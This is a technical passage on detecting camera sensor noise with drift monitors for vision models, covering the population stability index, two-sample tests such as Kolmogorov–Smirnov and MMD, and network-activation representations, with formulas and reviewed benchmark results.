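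The correlation of 0.73 means that health score and precision tended to fall together as the noise grew, but it does not show how far precision fell. A drop from 0.40 to 0.35 could produce the same correlation as a drop from 0.40 to 0.05, although the N/F entry rules out the larger drop. A manufacturer that tolerates only a 5% loss might still consider some of the warnings justified, but the published figures are not enough to determine this.

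Aher also compared the health index with simpler signals. Three general measures of image quality had correlations of 0.59 to 0.73 with precision and gave no warning before the detector failed. The detector's own confidence had a correlation of 0.90 but also gave warning too late. A measure of distance from clean images in a network's feature space had a correlation of 0.60 and gave warning 0.19 severity units before failure. The health index had a correlation of 0.95 and gave warning 0.47 units before failure, but these figures cover only the seven degradations that made the detector fail, which did not include noise.

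The noise result is also hard to transfer to a real camera. Aher describes the noise as combined shot and read noise but gives no σ for any severity, so readers cannot compare the strongest setting with ImageNet-C or with a hot sensor. Image size may also matter, because Aher measured the monitor's speed on inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. If KITTI images, which are 1242 × 375 pixels, are shrunk to that size by averaging, independent noise drops to about a third before it reaches the network. The tests on real photographs covered fog, rain and snow, and the monitor recognised the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84%. They did not include real sensor noise. Aher acknowledges that the twelve degradations also leave out dead pixels, thermal artefacts and long-term sensor ageing.

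## Comparing pixel histograms with the population stability index

A histogram of pixel values is simpler to monitor than an estimate of σ. The software counts the pixels in each brightness range and compares the counts with those of the reference set, without modelling the noise or separating it from the scene. A common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose records went into a credit model.

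### The index and its bins

To calculate PSI, an engineer divides the range of pixel values into bins. If q_s is the fraction of reference pixels in a bin and q_t is the fraction of live pixels in the same bin, then

PSI = Σ (q_s − q_t) ln(q_s/q_t)

where the sum runs over all bins. A bin contributes nothing if its two fractions are equal. Otherwise its contribution is positive, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Suppose four bins each hold 25% of the reference pixels, while the live images have 20% in the darkest bin, 30% in the brightest and 25% in the other two. The darkest bin contributes 0.05 × ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.011 and the brightest contributes 0.05 × ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.009, so PSI is 0.020.

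Multiplying out the formula splits it into two sums:

PSI = Σ q_s ln(q_s/q_t) + Σ q_t ln(q_t/q_s)

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution departs from another. The first starts from the reference histogram and the second from the live one. The two sums usually differ, but swapping the histograms does not change their total. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that PSI is therefore identical to the older Jeffreys divergence.

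The value of PSI depends on the bins. With a single bin, it is always zero. It is also zero if the histogram is symmetric and split into two bins at the average brightness, because half the pixels stay on each side however strong the noise is. Merging bins never increases the true PSI between two distributions, so finer bins can capture more of a change, but each holds fewer pixels, which makes its fraction less reliable. According to *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, practitioners often choose 10 or 20 bins without much justification.

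The order of the bins doesn't affect PSI, which treats every variable as a set of categories, as Tom (2022) notes in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If a tenth of the darkest bin's pixels move to another bin, PSI is the same whether they move to the next darkest bin or the brightest, provided those two bins started with the same fraction of the pixels.

If a bin is empty in one histogram but not in the other, the logarithm is infinite, and so is PSI. Noise makes this likely, since a picture of a dim tunnel may contain no bright pixels until noise produces a few. The unstable-population paper shows how often such gaps can occur even without noise. Its simulations drew samples from pairs of bell curves and let a standard program choose the bins, and PSI was finite in only 4 of 1,800 simulations.

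The usual remedy is to replace zero with a small number, such as the 0.0001 in the PSI function of the software module *Drift*. The result depends on that number. If a bin is empty in the reference set and holds 2% of the live pixels, it contributes 0.11 to PSI when the substitute is 0.0001 and 0.20 when it is 0.000001. The unstable-population paper instead adds a small amount to both fractions inside the logarithm, equivalent to spreading one extra observation over all the bins. This always gives a finite value and has almost no effect on well-filled bins.

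### The Ford experiment

In *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models*, Khademi, Hopka and Upadhyay (2023) of Ford Motor Company tried PSI on noisy road images. They used the LISA Traffic Light Dataset, which consists of video frames from San Diego, and computed PSI separately for the red, green and blue channels, using a public implementation at its default settings.

The first experiment used one daytime and one night-time image, with noise added at many strengths. The variance of Gaussian and speckle noise ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For salt-and-pepper noise, both the share of pixels replaced and the ratio of white to black varied. PSI mostly rose with noise strength in all three channels. With Gaussian noise, it exceeded 1 even at the lower variances in both images.

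The second experiment used 10,954 daytime and 11,527 night-time images and tested each type of noise at one setting. Gaussian and speckle noise had a variance of 0.1, and salt-and-pepper noise replaced half of all pixels. Khademi and colleagues describe PSI's response to Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise as high or moderate, and its response to speckle noise as moderate by day and lower at night. They acknowledge that these labels are ad hoc and know of no established way to set a PSI threshold for noise.

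Speckle noise hardly changes the histogram of a night image, because its strength is proportional to brightness and most of the image is dark. At a variance of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 (65 grey levels) for a pixel with brightness 0.8, but only 0.016 (4 grey levels) for one with brightness 0.05.

Khademi and colleagues conclude that PSI can help to detect "even small amounts of shifts", but they did not test small amounts of noise. Their smallest non-zero variance was 0.1, which gives σ = √0.1 = 0.316, or about 81 grey levels. This lies between the two highest severities of ImageNet-C. At a variance of 1, more than 60% of mid-grey pixels would become completely black or white. The salt-and-pepper setting in the second experiment replaced almost twice as many pixels as ImageNet-C's strongest impulse noise. Changes of this size are visible at a glance, and nearly any statistic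 would respond to them.

A second weakness is that Khademi and colleagues compared each noisy image with its own clean copy, so any difference between the histograms had to come from the noise. Without a clean copy, a deployed camera's monitor has to compare new street images with reference images that differ in weather, time of day and traffic. They limit their study to offline comparisons between development data and data collected later from vehicles, but those two sets also show different scenes. Neither experiment compared clean images with other clean images, so the results do not show whether noise would stand out from ordinary variation. The researchers also did not measure how much accuracy a model loses at a given PSI, although they call for work to establish that relationship.

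### How strongly a histogram responds to noise

To estimate the size of the response, suppose that the clean pixel values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and that the bins are very fine. Noise with variance σ² that is independent of the scene leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ, where ρ = σ²/s² is the noise ratio.

The unstable-population paper gives the formula for the divergence between two bell curves. Applied to the clean and the noisy pixels, it yields

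clean to noisy: ½ ln(1 + ρ) + 1/(2(1 + ρ)) − ½

noisy to clean: −½ ln(1 + ρ) + (1 + ρ)/2 − ½

The logarithms cancel in the sum, which simplifies to

PSI = ρ²/(2(1 + ρ))

If the whole image instead becomes brighter by an amount δ and nothing else changes, each divergence is δ²/(2s²), so PSI = δ²/s².

For weak noise, the first formula is close to σ⁴/(2s⁴). Halving the noise level therefore divides PSI by 16, while halving a brightness change divides it by only 4. The table applies both formulas to an ordinary photograph with s = 0.25 and to a plain scene with s = 0.05, such as an evenly lit sheet of metal.

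| Change in the image | PSI, ordinary photograph | PSI, plain scene |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.02 (5 grey levels) | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| Noise, σ = 0.08 (20 grey levels) | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Noise, σ = 0.316 (81 grey levels) | 0.49 | 20 |
| Brightness, δ = 0.08 (20 grey levels) | 0.10 | 2.6 |

In the ordinary photograph, a brightness change of 20 grey levels therefore has about twenty times the effect of noise at 20 grey levels. A brightness change of 4.4 grey levels, which a passing cloud can easily cause, has the same effect as that noise. The weakest noise in the table barely changes the histogram, although a noise estimator would detect it easily.

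PSI responds so weakly because a histogram discards the position of every pixel. Noise appears mainly as differences between neighbouring pixels that should be similar. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would make it look like television static, yet the PSI between the original and the shuffled version would be exactly zero. Khademi and colleagues also mention that PSI does not capture where in an image a change occurred, though they are concerned with diagnosing faults in the network.

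Real images can give much higher PSI values than the formula gives for s = 0.25, partly because many have sharply peaked histograms. A clear sky or a dark road puts a large share of the pixels into a few neighbouring grey levels, and even moderate noise spreads them over many more. The plain scene in the table is an extreme case, where noise at 20 grey levels gives a PSI almost 200 times higher than in the ordinary photograph. The clean images in the Ford experiment could be ordinary and still give a PSI above 1 once noise is added. In the bell-curve model, a standard deviation of 0.19 is enough at the lowest variance tested.

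Clipping can also raise PSI, because it collects all out-of-range values in the darkest and brightest bins. These bins contribute more when the clean image had few pixels in them. For example, if the share in the darkest of ten bins rises from 0.1% to 16%, that bin alone contributes 0.81. For a bell curve centred on mid-grey with s = 0.25, each outermost bin already holds about 5% of the clean pixels. In that case, ten equal bins with clipping give a PSI of 0.32 at σ = 0.316, which is less than the 0.49 in the table.

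Clipping brightens black areas by 0.4σ, or 32 grey levels at σ = 0.316, so part of the response to noise in a dark image is a response to the added brightness. The night-time results for Gaussian noise in the Ford experiment probably include this effect, because the scikit-image function that added the noise clips by default.

### Why exposure can imitate or hide noise

If the tone curve is ignored, changing the exposure scales the pixel values, which changes both their average and their spread. A 5% longer exposure increases the variance of the pixel values by about 10%, as does noise of σ = 0.08 in an ordinary photograph. Both changes widen the histogram, and the longer exposure also shifts it towards white, but a PSI value doesn't separate the effect of the shift from that of the widening.

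The effects can also cancel. If the exposure becomes about 5% shorter while noise of σ = 0.08 appears, the histogram keeps its original width. An average brightness of 0.5 falls by 7 grey levels, which gives a PSI of 0.011, and the noise does not affect this value. If later processing restores the average by adding a constant to every pixel, PSI drops to zero in the bell-curve model. Light haze can also offset the widening from noise because it reduces contrast.

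Automatic exposure produces a more common form of hidden noise. When the camera raises its gain at dusk, the histogram keeps roughly the same position while the noise grows. In the earlier example of a camera at 64 times its lowest gain, σ reached 0.065, which gives a PSI of only 0.002 in an ordinary photograph. Street lamps in the scene would change the PSI more than this noise does.

An engineer could subtract each image's average brightness before building the histogram. The histogram would then no longer respond to uniform brightness changes, but it would still respond to changes in contrast and content. For example, more white lorries than usual on a road would widen the histogram whether or not the sensor is noisy.

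### Thresholds borrowed from credit scoring

Most users interpret PSI with a rule of thumb: a value below 0.10 means little change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 calls for action. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without regard to the rates of false alarms or missed changes. The limits are also used outside banking, sometimes with changes. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2.

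By the bell-curve formula, noise in an ordinary photograph with s = 0.25 reaches the lower credit-scoring limit, a PSI of 0.10, at σ = 0.19 (48 grey levels), close to severity 3 of ImageNet-C. It reaches the upper limit, 0.25, at σ = 0.25 (64 grey levels), when its variance equals that of the image. A monitor with these limits would miss noise that ruins many vision models, yet it would raise alarms over brightness changes of 20 grey levels at the lower limit and 32 at the upper, which a model may tolerate well.

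Fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. Even without a shift, two random samples fall into the bins in slightly different proportions, and PSI tends to be larger when there are fewer observations. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this with equally filled bins and a fixed reference. With ten bins and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 observations, 0.9% of samples of 100, and almost no samples of 200.

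Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same pattern in a simulated month of monitoring census data with 14 variables and no drift. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150, and on none at 300 or more.

Statistical theory offers a threshold that adapts to the sample. If n reference observations and m live observations come from the same distribution, then for large samples

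PSI × nm/(n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo. The chi-squared distribution appears because, for small differences, PSI is nearly equal to the sum of (q_s − q_t)²/q_s, the quantity behind the classical chi-squared test. With ten bins and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m). This equals 0.34 for two samples of 100 and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000.

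The size of the reference sample also matters. If n is much larger than m, the factor nm/(n + m) is close to m, and some users apply m in every case. Ba shows that with five bins and two samples of equal size, this simplification raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

The formula fails for images because it assumes that the observations are independent. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same wall, road or patch of sky, so they have similar values and add little information. One colour channel of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and treating them as independent gives a threshold of 0.0007 for a comparison of two images with ten bins. In an ordinary photograph, a brightness change of less than 2 grey levels is enough to exceed this threshold. Suppose as a crude model that an image consists of 196 uniform blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, each with an independent brightness.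 With only 196 independent observations, the correct threshold is 0.17, which is 256 times higher. Using 0.0007 instead would cause a false alarm in practically every comparison of two images.

Collecting more images doesn't solve this problem if they come from the same stretch of video. A hundred consecutive frames from a car waiting at a red light show nearly the same scene. Choosing one random pixel from each of many unrelated images would satisfy the assumption but discard almost all the data.

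Even a correct significance test will flag changes too small to matter when the sample is large. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which a later section covers, rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI is only 0.0001, but that exceeds the chi-squared threshold of 0.00004 for a fixed reference, so it would also raise an alarm.

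Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin's share has changed by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. For a vision system, this comes closer to separating harmful shifts from benign ones, although someone would still have to find out which histogram changes harm the model. The method also assumes independent observations.

As in the factory camera example, the safest way to set the threshold is to use PSI values from many windows of normal images. This accounts for dependence between pixels and ordinary changes of scene, but the resulting threshold can be too high to detect anything but strong noise. Suppose the average brightness of single images varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a window holds 100 images of unrelated scenes. The window average then has a standard deviation of 0.01, and for an ordinary spread of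 pixel values (s = 0.25), this variation alone raises PSI above 0.011 in 1% of windows. Noise has to reach about 25 grey levels to produce the same value. If the window holds consecutive video frames, the average varies more and the noise has to be stronger still.

### Other histogram distances

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the trouble with empty bins. It compares each histogram with the average of the two, which is zero only where both are zero. Its formula is

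JS = ½ Σ q_s ln(q_s/m) + ½ Σ q_t ln(q_t/m), with m = (q_s + q_t)/2

and its value never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. Ba recommends it when some bins hold few observations. For small changes it is about one eighth of PSI, whatever the cause of the change. It therefore ranks noise and brightness changes almost exactly as PSI does, and a monitor gains stability from it but no sensitivity to noise.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of grey values. It is the average distance that pixel values must move along the brightness scale to turn one histogram into the other. It needs no bins, and it is easier to interpret because it is measured in grey levels. If every pixel brightens by 20 grey levels, the distance is 20. In the bell-curve model, noise produces a distance of 0.8 × s × (√(1 + ρ) − 1). With s = 0.25, noise at 20 grey levels gives a distance of only 2.5 grey levels, and noise at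 5 grey levels gives 0.16. Brightness changes therefore dominate the Wasserstein distance even more than they dominate PSI.

Changing the monitored quantity helps detect noise far more than changing the distance measure. An engineer can compute PSI from a histogram of the finest diagonal wavelet coefficients, which the previous section used to estimate σ. If these coefficients normally have a standard deviation of 1 grey level, noise of 1 grey level gives ρ = 1 and a PSI of 0.25. The pixel histogram of an ordinary photograph reaches that PSI only when the noise is 64 grey levels. These figures are rough, because the coefficients' distribution is more sharply peaked than a bell curve, and texture or denoising distorts the coefficients just as it distorts an estimate of σ. A uniform brightness change, however, cancels in every coefficient that clipping does not affect.

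## Testing a batch of images against a reference set

A pixel histogram pools the pixels of all images and discards which image each pixel came from. A two-sample test instead treats each image as one observation. It calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the window and the reference set came from the same distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%.

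A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and many tests lose power when each observation has so many dimensions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore first reduce each image to a short representation, then apply a standard statistical test to the representations. Most later work has copied these two steps. Their study compares many combinations of the two on the same simulated shifts, including Gaussian noise.

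### Representations and tests

The simplest representation is the raw image. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along the first few. Random projections use randomly chosen directions instead. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and the compressed version is the representation. Rabanser and colleagues reduced images to 32 numbers with each of these three methods. They also used the softmax outputs of an image classifier, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. This representation requires no extra computation, because the deployed model already produces it.

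Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the numbers in a representation at once. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two representations, and s sets the scale, usually from the median distance in the data. The kernel is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are two different reference images, and y and y′ two different live ones, then

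MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is close to zero when a live image resembles the reference images as much as the reference images resemble one another. To obtain a p-value, the software pools the two groups, divides them again at random and recomputes MMD² many times. If T of B random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1). The number of image pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues ran this test on at most 1,000 live images.

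The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. Let F_p(z) be the fraction of reference images for which that number is at most z, and F_q(z) the same fraction for the live images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

A representation with K numbers requires K tests, and each can give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the intended false-alarm rate. With 32 numbers and α = 5%, the limit for each test is 0.16%. The correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% regardless of how the numbers depend on one another, but it often makes the test stricter than necessary.

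A third approach trains a new classifier to tell live images from reference images. The engineer uses half of each group for training and measures accuracy on the rest. Without a shift, nothing distinguishes the groups and the classifier is right about half the time. A binomial test checks whether its accuracy is better than chance. With 100 held-out images, it has to classify at least 61 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

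### How many images noise requires

The choice of representation matters more than the choice of test, and for noise one can calculate by how much. White noise adds σ² to the variance of every principal component of whole images, just as it does for image patches. If a component's variance across clean images is λ, the noise ratio is

ρ = σ²/λ

Principal component analysis chooses the directions with the largest λ, so it keeps exactly those in which noise changes the least.

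Suppose a component follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without noise. Noise widens the curve to a standard deviation of √(1 + ρ), or about 1 + ρ/2. The gap between the two cumulative distributions at a point z is then approximately

(ρ/2) × z × φ(z)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The product z × φ(z) has its maximum of 0.242 at z = 1, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 0.12ρ.

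When the reference set is very large, m live images exceed the 5% limit if the observed distance is more than 1.36/√m. Setting 0.12ρ equal to this limit gives

m ≈ 126/ρ²

At ρ = 0.1, the test needs about 12,600 images per window to detect the noise in more than three quarters of windows. If the reference set is only as large as the window, each needs twice as many images. Correcting for 32 components raises 126 to 244, which nearly doubles the number of images needed.

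A shift in the mean is much easier to detect than a change in variance. If the mean moves by a fraction d of the standard deviation, the same method gives a distance of about 0.4d, and the test needs about 11.6/d² images. A brightness change that moves a component's mean by a tenth of its standard deviation therefore takes about 1,200 images to detect, while noise that raises the component's variance by a tenth takes ten times as many.

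In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the first 32 components contain about 80% of the variance, according to Rabanser and colleagues. If each pixel value varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. The first 32 components then have an average variance of 4.8, and the other 3,040 an average of 0.013. The table applies the formulas to these variances for Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 (20 grey levels), ImageNet-C's mildest level for images of ordinary size, assuming every number follows a bell curve.

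| Numbers tested | Variance without noise | Noise ratio ρ | Images needed, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 leading components (average) | 4.8 | 0.0013 | about 140 million |
| The 3,072 pixel values | 0.0625 | 0.10 | about 40,000 |
| The 3,040 other components (average) | 0.013 | 0.51 | about 2,400 |

The leading components differ in variance, but even one with a tenth of the average variance would need over a million images. At the strongest ImageNet-C level, σ = 0.38, the average leading component would still need about 270,000. In practice, a monitor would detect strong noise with fewer images, because clipping can also change the average brightness, which affects the leading components.

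The components that the reduction throws away are therefore the useful ones, and they are the ones that Chen and colleagues' noise estimator keeps.

An engineer can also use the estimated noise level as a single-number representation of each image. In the factory camera example, the failed fan raised the average estimate by 0.20 grey levels. This is one standard deviation of the single-image estimates and gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.38, which a test can detect with about 13 unrelated images. A test on one pixel with a standard deviation of 0.25 would need about five billion images to detect the same fault.

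MMD on raw pixels dilutes noise in a similar way. As a rough model, suppose that any two clean images are about equally far apart and that s is the square of that distance. The kernel is then e^(−1) for two clean images, e^(−1−ρ/2) for a clean and a noisy one, and e^(−1−ρ) for two noisy ones, where ρ is the noise ratio of a pixel. Putting these into the formula gives

MMD² = e^(−1) × (1 − e^(−ρ/2))² ≈ 0.09ρ²

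At ρ = 0.1 this is about 0.0009, while kernel values range from 0 to 1. Distances between real photographs vary widely, so the test needs many images to detect such a small value.

Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. If only a fraction f of the live images are noisy, the gap between the cumulative distributions is multiplied by f, and the number of images needed is multiplied by 1/f². Detecting a loose connector that affects one frame in ten therefore requires 100 times as many images as detecting one that affects every frame. Testing images individually may be better in that case.

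All these numbers refer to independent images. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures 12,600 frames in seven minutes, but if the scene changes only every five seconds, collecting 12,600 different scenes takes more than 17 hours.

### What the first benchmark found

Rabanser and colleagues tested their monitors on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise with σ of 1, 10 and 100 to 10%, 50% or all of the live images. These values are presumably in grey levels, which would be 0.004, 0.04 and 0.39 on the 0–1 scale, because σ = 1 on that scale would already obscure any image. Each detection rate covers 30 runs, from two datasets, three fractions of noisy images and five random splits of the data.

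Averaged over all types of shift, including rotated images and missing classes, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs had the highest detection rate. With 10,000 live images, they detected 79% of shifts, compared with 72% for tests on raw pixels and 63% for tests on principal components. Softmax outputs became the usual baseline for later research because of these averages. However, they did poorly on noise, with detection rates of 10%, 37% and 100% for the three noise strengths at 10,000 images.

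The rate of 0.10 means three detections in 30 runs. Even without noise, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce three or more alarms in 30 independent runs about one time in five, so this result is very weak evidence of detection. The middle rate is harder to interpret because it combines results from all three fractions of noisy images. A monitor could reach 0.37 by detecting nearly every case in which all images were noisy and almost none of the others.

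The benchmark is also small by current standards, with images at most 32 pixels on a side and a modest 2015 network, ResNet-18, as its classifier. Its exact rates are a poor guide to how a modern detector would do on street scenes, but the reason for the low sensitivity applies more widely. Training teaches a classifier to give the same answer for images that differ only in irrelevant details, such as faint noise.

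Rabanser and colleagues knew that a shift could in principle leave the representation unchanged and go undetected, but speculated that, without an adversary, such cases "may be exceedingly unlikely". Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) give this some mathematical support in *MAGDiff*. They prove that almost any change in the distribution of images also changes the distribution of a network's outputs, as long as the network is continuous and its output isn't constant. But they point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the size of the change. The theorem applies to sensor noise, yet the monitor can still miss it, because detecting a tiny change in the representation can require more images than the camera will ever record.

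### Tests that learn what to look for

A fixed representation can discard the noise before the test begins. A classifier trained to separate live from reference images can instead learn which differences best distinguish the two sets. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, automated this approach with software that chooses and tunes the model.

Their method uses half of the images to train a function h, called a witness, that should be high for reference images and low for live ones. On the other half it computes

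τ = mean of h over reference images − mean of h over live images

For large samples, the probability of an alarm at level α is

Φ(√N × τ/v − z_α)

where N is the total number of images in the second half, v measures the random variation of h, Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is 1.645 for α = 5%. In this formula, τ stands for the true difference in means. The best witness is the one with the largest τ/v. Kübler and colleagues prove that an engineer can find it by ordinary regression, labelling reference images 1 and live images 0 and minimizing the squared error. With groups of equal size, the ideal witness is the probability that an image comes from the reference set.

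The older classifier test is a special case in which h can only be 0 or 1, and τ is then twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half. Rounding the probabilities this way loses information. Across the benchmark's shifts, with 500 images, it lowered the detection rate from 0.61 to 0.51.

Kübler and colleagues repeated the benchmark with witnesses trained on raw pixels and on softmax outputs. The table combines their noise results with those of the original study.

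| Representation and test | σ = 1, 1,000 images | σ = 10, 1,000 images | σ = 100, 1,000 images | σ = 1, 10,000 images | σ = 10, 10,000 images | σ = 100, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Softmax outputs, learned witness | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
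| Raw pixels, learned witness | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A better test did not improve detection from the softmax outputs, because they no longer contained the information needed to detect the noise. The same kind of test on raw pixels detected even the faintest noise in 24 of 30 runs. For several other shifts, softmax outputs worked better than raw pixels, especially when there were few images.

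The raw-pixel result is probably too good to carry over to a real camera. Tenfold stronger noise raised the detection rate only from 0.80 to 0.83, which suggests something other than noise strength mattered. MNIST digits stand on a perfectly black background, so the pixels near the border are nearly always exactly zero. Even slight noise makes up to half of them non-zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for such a pixel is 0.5, and about 20 images are enough to detect it, even after correcting for all 784 pixels. A real sensor always has some noise in dark areas, so a small increase there would be much harder to detect.

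The learned test also had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, since the software treats pixels as columns in a table. A convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, could learn to subtract neighbouring pixels and so estimate noise. But it would need training images from the live camera, and a simple estimator might detect the fault before enough of them had been collected.

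*Conformal C2ST* (2025) addresses the problem of weak classifiers in the classifier two-sample test (C2ST). It sets aside some reference images for calibration and ranks each live image's classifier score among theirs. If high scores indicate live images, an image that scores higher than 95% of the calibration images gets a p-value of about 0.05. The p-values of many live images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there is no shift, but they pile up towards one end if there is. Because the method uses ranks instead of counting correct decisions, a classifier that is right only slightly more than half the time can still contribute evidence, though the method can't restore information that the representation has lost.

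### Activations inside the network

The deployed network also offers representations from earlier stages of its computation, where it has discarded less of the image. MAGDiff, the method of Arnal and colleagues, uses one of the network's dense layers, in which every input is connected to every output. For a given image, it multiplies each connection's weight by the activation that enters it, which yields a matrix of numbers. Beforehand, it averages these matrices over up to 1,000 training images of each class. The representation of a new image is the list of its distances from the class averages:

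MAGDiff(x)_i = ‖G(x) − G_i‖

where G(x) is the image's matrix, G_i is the average for class i, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Ten classes give ten numbers, the same as softmax outputs, so both representations can use identical Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the same correction.

Arnal and colleagues compared them at six noise strengths, labelled I to VI. The first table shows the percentage of tests that detected noise on MNIST when half of 100 live images were noisy.

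| Representation | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGDiff | 7.2 | 29.3 | 61.9 | 93.3 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Softmax outputs | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 72.3 | 98.9 |

On CIFAR-10, under the same conditions, MAGDiff detected noise of strength IV in 81% of tests and softmax outputs detected it in 30%. The difference was larger on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes. With 1,000 images, all noisy at strength II, the rates were 99.9% and 10.3%. One of the Imagenette results may contain a copying error, since the MAGDiff rates for strengths IV and VI are identical at all seven sample sizes.

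Part of the advantage on MNIST may come from the correction rather than the representation. A test at the 5% level is allowed to raise false alarms in up to 5% of windows. At strength I, the softmax test raised practically no alarms in 1,500 repetitions, so its false-alarm rate must have been close to zero. Setting its threshold from normal windows could make it more sensitive while keeping false alarms within 5%, which would narrow the gap. This explanation does not apply to Imagenette, where the softmax test raised alarms a few percent of the time even at small sample sizes.

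The paper gives no σ for its six strengths. Arnal and colleagues chose them for each dataset so that the weakest was nearly undetectable and the strongest easy to detect. The results therefore rank the two representations but do not show how much sensor noise either one can detect.

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found a less consistent advantage when they tested an earlier version of MAGDiff on small networks made only of dense layers. They also proposed their own representation, deep graph persistence, which describes how strongly an image activates the paths from each input pixel to each output. A path's strength is that of its weakest connection. The table gives their detection rates (%) for Gaussian noise with 100 images, averaged over several noise strengths and networks.

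| Representation | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 18.9 | 43.1 | 65.0 |
| MAGDiff | 38.5 | 32.8 | 51.3 |
| Deep graph persistence | 50.9 | 40.7 | 79.2 |

Softmax outputs beat MAGDiff on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The networks and noise strengths differed from those in the MAGDiff paper, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a team can't assume that a representation that worked for another network will work for its own. In both studies, at least one internal representation detected noise on CIFAR-10 at least twice as often as softmax outputs did.

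The depth of the chosen layer also affects detection. On MNIST, averaged over all shifts, MAGDiff's detection rate was 51.9% with the last dense layer and 56.4% with the third from last. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. Earlier layers are closer to the pixels and have removed less of the noise. For the same reason, they should also respond more to harmless changes in the scene, although these experiments did not test that.

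### A reproduction, and a lesson about sampling

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* benchmark before applying similar tests to data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. It reproduced Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels and random projections, as well as MMD. The detection rates differed from the original ones by an average of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the method, and by at most 0.14. The reproduction did not include softmax outputs, so it did not test the original study's best-known result.

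Pullu and colleagues report the median p-value for Gaussian noise over both datasets and all three noise strengths. For raw pixels, this median fell below 0.05 with 50 images when all of them were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. These results fit the 1/f² rule, which predicts 200 images for half and 5,000 for a tenth, because the study tested no sample size between 1,000 and 10,000. MNIST's black borders probably help explain why 50 images were enough when all were noisy.

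Random projections did worse than raw pixels. Even with all images noisy, the median p-value was 0.071 at 1,000 images and fell below 0.05 only at 10,000. Each random projection mixes many pixels, including black border pixels that would reveal the noise on their own and others that vary widely. MMD reached a p-value of 0.016 at 1,000 images when all were noisy, but stayed near 0.4 when only a tenth were.

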